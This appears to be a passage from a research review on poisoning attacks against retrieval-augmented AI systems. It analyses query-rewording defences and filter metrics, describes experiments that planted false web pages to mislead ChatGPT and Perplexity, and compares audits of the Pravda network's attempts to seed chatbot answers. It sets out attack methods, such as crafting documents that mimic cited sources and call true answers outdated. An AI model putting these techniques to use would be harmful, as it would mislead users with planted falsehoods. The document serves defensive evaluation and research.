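A fall in attack success from 88% to 81% could mean that rewording stopped 7 attacks in 100 and did nothing else. It could also mean that rewording stopped 15 and caused 8 others to succeed. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, propose a test that separates these cases. It runs every question four times, with and without planted passages and with and without the defence, and keeps everything else the same. Let r be the share of answers that match the attacker's. Then

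N = r(poisoned, undefended) − r(poisoned, defended)

H = r(clean, defended) − r(clean, undefended)

N is the net reduction, the attacks prevented minus those introduced. H measures how often the defence produces the attacker's answer when nobody has planted anything.

One study tested detectors that make the system decline to answer when the retrieved texts look suspicious, and three defences that change how it answers. It did not test rewording. On 100 HotpotQA questions, with Llama 3 8B as the generator and a budget of one planted passage per question, its version of TrustRAG prevented 20 answers that contained the attacker's target but introduced 20 new ones, so the total stayed at 60. A second defence, which answers from each text separately and combines the keywords, prevented 15 and introduced 15. With a budget of five passages, TrustRAG prevented 65 and introduced one.

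Dahal and Xiong read the 40 changed TrustRAG answers and confirmed 16 of the 20 preventions but only 6 of the 20 introductions. In the other 14, the system mentioned the attacker's answer while questioning or rejecting it, and text matching counted that as a success. When a language model instead judged whether the same TrustRAG outputs endorsed the false claim, it counted 35 successes without the defence and 11 with it. The model agreed with human reviewers on 64 of the 69 answers where it gave a firm verdict, but it gave no firm verdict on another 26.

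A third defence told the generator to be cautious about unreliable evidence. This raised the number of endorsed false answers from 35 to 61, according to the same judge.

Rewording can also make some attacks succeed that would otherwise have failed. With paraphrasing, the success rate of CorruptRAG-AS on Natural Questions rose from 89% to 96%, so paraphrasing caused seven more successes per 100 questions than it prevented. For attacks whose success rate fell, the published averages don't show how many new successes paraphrasing introduced.

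The clean runs matter as well. Suppose, using invented figures, that the attacker's answer appears in 2% of a clean system's answers, perhaps through ordinary error, and in 6% once the system paraphrases questions. Combined with the 88% and 81% for Confundo, these figures give N = 7 and H = 4. A researcher who compared only how much the planted passages raised the rate would find a rise of 86 points without the defence and 75 with it, and might report an 11-point improvement. Four of those points would come from the defence making the clean system worse. For TrustRAG on HotpotQA, N = 0 and H = 12, so the whole apparent gain came from extra mentions of the attacker's answer on the clean corpus.

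Dahal and Xiong also regenerated the answers with all the planted passages removed, and then with only one planted passage kept at a time. With a budget of five passages on Natural Questions, the attacker's answer appeared for 92 questions. In 91 of these, at least one planted passage was enough to produce it on its own. Rewording that pushes four of the five passages out of the top-k may therefore fail to stop the attack if the fifth can produce the answer alone.

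### Passages that carry a copy of the question

The results of rewording tests also depend on how the planted passages were built. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) study filters that inspect each retrieved text before the generator sees it. They found that many reported successes rely on cues an attacker needn't provide, such as the copy of the target question that PoisonedRAG puts in its passages. Of 21 published evaluations of defences, at least 8 used passages containing the question, and another 5 used passages that stood out by length or repetition. Twelve of the 21 did not report a false-positive rate, the share of legitimate texts that the filter would wrongly remove.

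Kumar and Sahaym deleted only the copied question from the original PoisonedRAG passages, and the retriever still returned 93% of them for their target questions. RAGuard, a published filter that they rebuilt, missed 19% of the passages with the question and 76% without it. Its AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.76. AUROC is the chance that a filter rates a random planted text as more suspicious than a random legitimate one, and 0.5 is equal to guessing. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a filter will remove planted texts. In another of their tests, a filter kept an AUROC of 0.95 but missed nearly every planted text at the threshold it used.

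Tests of rewording probably overstate its benefit when the poisoned passage opens with a copy of the user's question, because paraphrasing the question removes the exact match. Rewording does less to weaken an attack that doesn't rely on a copy, as AuthChain's small losses under the same retriever suggest. A convincing test would include both kinds of passage, because an operator can't choose which kind an attacker plants.

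Rewording the question may also weaken filtering. Some filters look for texts that match the query suspiciously well. If the system paraphrases the question first and gives the filter only the paraphrase, a passage containing the original wording no longer matches exactly and may pass. Giving the filter the original question as well would avoid this with little extra work.

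## What has been observed in public search assistants

In laboratory tests, researchers build the corpus, pick the retriever and write the queries. ChatGPT, Perplexity and similar assistants search the open web, and an outsider can't see which pages compete with a planted one, how the assistant rewrites a question before searching, or what other people type. Some researchers have planted pages on the web and checked whether the assistants' answers changed. Others have asked assistants about false claims that a propaganda network had already published.

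### Planting pages where an assistant looks

An assistant usually lists its sources so that users can check the answer. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The RAG Paradox*, point out that the list also shows an attacker where to publish, because it can include sites such as Wikipedia, Reddit and LinkedIn, where users write the content. In a pilot study, they invented a person called Vyrelin Drosamir and put a profile of him on LinkedIn and Wikipedia. ChatGPT and Perplexity both used the profile in their answers.

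In the full attack, the attacker asks the assistant the target question and collects the documents it displays. A language model identifies which parts of the question each document covers, then writes a false document that covers the same parts and describes the correct answer as outdated. The attacker learns what kinds of documents the retriever selects without access to the retriever itself, but must know the target question.

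Choi and colleagues tried this on ChatGPT and Perplexity. They used five questions about each of several fictional people and rare species, ten everyday questions and ten questions about products. They first checked that the assistants answered the questions correctly, so accuracy started at 100%.

| Questions about | ChatGPT: cited a planted page | ChatGPT: accuracy afterwards | Perplexity: cited a planted page | Perplexity: accuracy afterwards |
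|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional people | 75% | 40% | 100% | 30% |
| Rare species | 25% | 75% | 100% | 30% |
| Everyday matters | 10% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Products | 10% | 90% | 70% | 30% |

In five of the eight comparisons, accuracy fell by exactly the share of questions for which the assistant cited a planted page, so the gap between the assistants on everyday and product questions seems to come mostly from retrieval. Choi and colleagues suggest that Perplexity responds more to recent web content, while ChatGPT relies more on what it learned in training.

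The samples are so small that ChatGPT's 10% is a single question. Choi and colleagues started from questions that the assistants had answered correctly, so ordinary variation between runs could only lower the score, and the procedure they describe has no second run without the planted pages for comparison. The fictional people are a special case because the researchers wrote both the true and the false pages, and so controlled how much true text there was. The product questions are closer to real use. Perplexity first answered that the Oura Ring, a wearable health tracker, might qualify for reimbursement from US health savings accounts. After the researchers published a false document about a change in the tax rules, it answered that the ring no longer qualified.

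#### An earlier version without target questions

Choi and colleagues had used a different attack in their first preprint. Without choosing target questions first, they collected documents from the sites that assistants cite, reversed and shuffled the facts in them, and published the altered versions. Both assistants cited these pages for 99% of the questions about fictional people, and accuracy fell to 5% for ChatGPT and 35% for Perplexity. For rare species, ChatGPT cited them for 20% of the questions and Perplexity for 40%, and accuracy fell to 85% for both.

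That seems to be only limited evidence that an attacker can succeed without foreseeing any query, because some of the test questions fit the false documents suspiciously well. One asks which initiative the fictional architect Caelis Novarre opposed, but he opposes it only in the planted profile. In the true one, he pioneered it. Another asks when a rare frog's breeding "never" occurs. Someone who had read only honest pages would be unlikely to phrase the questions this way. The researchers also told the assistants to compare sources and prefer reliable ones, which few users do.

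A fall in accuracy doesn't always mean that the assistant gave the false claim as its answer. After the attack, Perplexity answered a question about the same frog's snout by reporting that its sources disagreed. In both versions, the online tests used prepared questions. Choi and colleagues mention paraphrased queries only among their offline experiments, so the online figures don't measure how much success depends on the wording.

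### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material from Russian state media, officials and influencers. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) is an audit of the network's effect on chatbots, written for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. The AI Incident Database (2025), an archive of reports on AI failures, reproduces the full text. According to the audit, the sites target 49 countries in dozens of languages, and some specialise in subjects such as NATO or Donald Trump. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced the sites to an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

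The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated in February 2025 that the network published 20,273 articles every 48 hours, or about 3.6 million a year. Few people read them. NewsGuard gives one of the English-language sites 955 unique visitors a month, and the American Sunlight Project found that the network's 67 Telegram channels had 43 followers on average. The nonprofit concluded that the sites were probably meant for AI models, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". (LLM stands for large language model.)

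Grooming in this sense could work by getting the articles into a model's training data, or by getting an assistant to retrieve them while answering a question. Only retrieval resembles the attacks on RAG systems, and its clearest sign is a link in the answer. An assistant might also find the material indirectly, through a site such as Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted Wikipedia links to the network's sites, including 28 in Bashkir and 25 in Tatar, two minority languages of Russia.

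PoisonedRAG fits a passage to one question, whereas the network publishes on so many subjects that some article will match whatever people ask. That breadth doesn't establish whom the articles are for. A huge output with almost no readers is what one would expect from an attempt to influence AI models, but also from an operation that is paid by volume or mainly wants to climb search rankings. Viginum did find deliberate efforts to raise the sites in search results.

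John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, made the most direct statement of intent when he told a roundtable there in January 2025 that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The network has repeated stories that Dougan invented, but NewsGuard doesn't describe him as running it.

### Two audits with very different rates

In an audit published on 6 March 2025, Sadeghi and Blachez tested 15 false claims that the network had spread, using three styles of prompt for each. An "innocent" prompt is a neutral question about the claim, a "leading" prompt requests details as if the claim were true, and a "malign" prompt is meant to get the chatbot to produce misinformation, in some cases by working around its safeguards.

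Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues replied with a peer-reviewed study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), in a Harvard Kennedy School journal. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 yes-or-no questions to the ordinary web versions of ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. Five questions came from the NewsGuard audit, three covered well-known claims that major media had debunked, and five covered details found only in Pravda articles. They asked each chatbot every question eight times, four from Manchester and four from Bern.

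| | Sadeghi and Blachez | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated the false claim | 33.55% | 5% |
| Linked to a Pravda site | 12% | 8% |

The two audits differ much less in how often chatbots linked to Pravda than in how often they repeated the false claims. Without the three well-known claims, none of which produced a Pravda link, the later audit's linking rate rises to 11%. So the chatbots seem to have retrieved Pravda pages about equally often in both audits. Most of the disagreement is about what the chatbots then wrote and how the researchers scored it.

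#### Leading questions and hedged answers

The most obvious difference is in the prompts. Two-thirds of the NewsGuard prompts were leading or malign. One of these was "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" In response, six of the ten chatbots repeated the false claim that he had banned Donald Trump's social network. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, which doesn't assume that he had.

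NewsGuard tested each claim with three styles of prompt (innocent, leading and malign), which comes close to a rewording test, but its text gives only one rate for all three. The 151 false answers could all have come from the 300 leading and malign prompts, or almost all from the 150 innocent ones, though neither extreme is likely. The question "Did fighters of the Azov battalion burn an effigy of Trump?" reads like an innocent prompt, and four of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact.

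The studies also scored answers differently. NewsGuard counted an answer that repeated the claim as misinformation even if it added a "caveat urging caution", while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. They accuse NewsGuard of confusing repeated claims with claims that chatbots had flagged as disinformation. But NewsGuard's published rules class a flagged claim as a debunk, so the criticism applies mainly to hedged answers. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, 20 answers that linked to Pravda described the claim as unverified or as one of several conflicting reports. Counting all 20 as misinformation would raise their figure from 5% to about 10%. Hedged answers without Pravda links might raise it further, but the scoring difference alone is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

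#### What had changed by April

Alyukov and colleagues ran their test almost seven weeks after NewsGuard published several of the false claims along with corrections. By then the web held accurate text that closely matched the questions and could compete with the Pravda articles. In November 2025 a writer for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) tried the Azov and Truth Social claims on ChatGPT and Copilot. Both chatbots called the claims false and linked to fact-checkers. The writer calls this quick test anecdotal, and the companies may simply have changed their systems.

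Results also differed between versions of the same chatbot. In Manchester, ChatGPT-4o supported the false claim in 6% of answers and the smaller 4o-mini in none. Grok-2 also supported it in none, while Grok-3, tested on a shorter list of seven questions, supported it in 10%. Each figure comes from 52 answers or fewer, so each difference amounts to about three answers.

#### False answers mostly came without Pravda links

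In the NewsGuard audit, 151 answers repeated a false claim, but only 56 answers of any kind linked to Pravda articles. At least 95 of the false answers (63%) therefore had no link to Pravda. The chatbots may have picked up the claims from leading questions, from their training data, or from other sites, since the network only republishes material.

The same split is sharper in the later study. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers and never linked to a Pravda site. Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers with Pravda links, but only two of the false answers. Just four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Which assistant looks worst therefore depends on whether an audit counts false answers or Pravda links.

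### A flood of articles or a lack of competing ones

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda links to data voids, subjects on which a search finds little reliable text. In a void, the threshold for reaching the top-k is low. Their results for four related questions to Copilot show how much this could matter.

| Subject of the question | Answers that linked to Pravda, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| US laboratories developing biological weapons in Ukraine | 0 |
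| The CIA building two dozen such laboratories in Ukraine | 0 |
| US laboratories developing biological weapons in Armenia | 8 |
| The Pentagon supervising 13 such laboratories in Armenia | 4 |

The first and third questions differ only in the country they name. Major media had debunked the Ukrainian claim many times, while the Armenian claim had received little attention. The result for the CIA question suggests that a narrow question isn't enough to produce a Pravda link, perhaps because debunkings of the general Ukrainian claim also match that question well. The overall rate of 8% doesn't show how much the results varied by question. Copilot linked to Pravda in all eight answers to three of the 13 questions, in half of the answers to one, and in none of the answers to the other nine.

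Alyukov and colleagues take the pattern as evidence against grooming, because they would expect a successful campaign to produce links on all kinds of questions. But mass publishing would also show up first on topics that few other sources cover. A network that publishes on almost everything is likely to have an article on such a topic, and the article ranks because it has little competition. The audits only observed cases where the network had an article and competing text was scarce, so they can't be used to separate the effects of the two.

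To separate the two, a researcher could compare voids the network has covered with similar ones it hasn't, or publish reliable pages on some of the subjects and ask again. The laboratory tests that added correct texts to the corpus suggest that even a few such pages would make a large difference.

The results also don't show whether anyone deliberately targeted the data voids, and a chatbot's answer looks the same either way. Alyukov and colleagues argue that a campaign to exploit the voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas the Pravda sites copy and translate pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered it. But they acknowledge that they can't rule out deliberate targeting. Lawfare, which publishes analysis of security and law, argues that some failures are unintended effects of false stories spreading across the web and others result from direct attempts to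 corrupt AI systems. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may target data voids on purpose.

### How often ordinary users would see a false answer

An audit measures how often a chatbot gives a false answer when someone asks about a claim in the auditor's words. The share of all answers affected is

P(a user asks about the claim) × P(false answer, given the wording that users choose)

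and outsiders know neither number. If one question in 10,000 concerned such claims, an invented figure, the 33.55% rate would mean about one false answer in 30,000 and the 5% rate one in 200,000. Alyukov and colleagues judge that most users are unlikely to meet these claims, because they would have to ask a very specific question about a poorly covered subject and the chatbot's safeguards would have to fail. Yet someone in Armenia who had heard the rumour might well ask whether US laboratories there are developing biological weapons, and Copilot linked to Pravda every time.

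They also repeated questions with identical wording, and the answers varied by chance. Two runs of the same chatbot disagreed about the false claim in 3% to 4% of cases for three of the chatbots and in 17% for Gemini. To test rewording on a live assistant, a researcher would therefore have to ask each wording several times to distinguish the effect of the new words from chance variation.

They used English prompts in both locations, although the network publishes in dozens of languages. These rates don't cover languages with fewer reliable sources, where voids may be more common, as the earlier invented example of Welsh and English pages suggests. Alyukov and colleagues ask AI companies to release aggregated data on how people use their chatbots, which could show how many people ask about these claims, in which languages and in what words.
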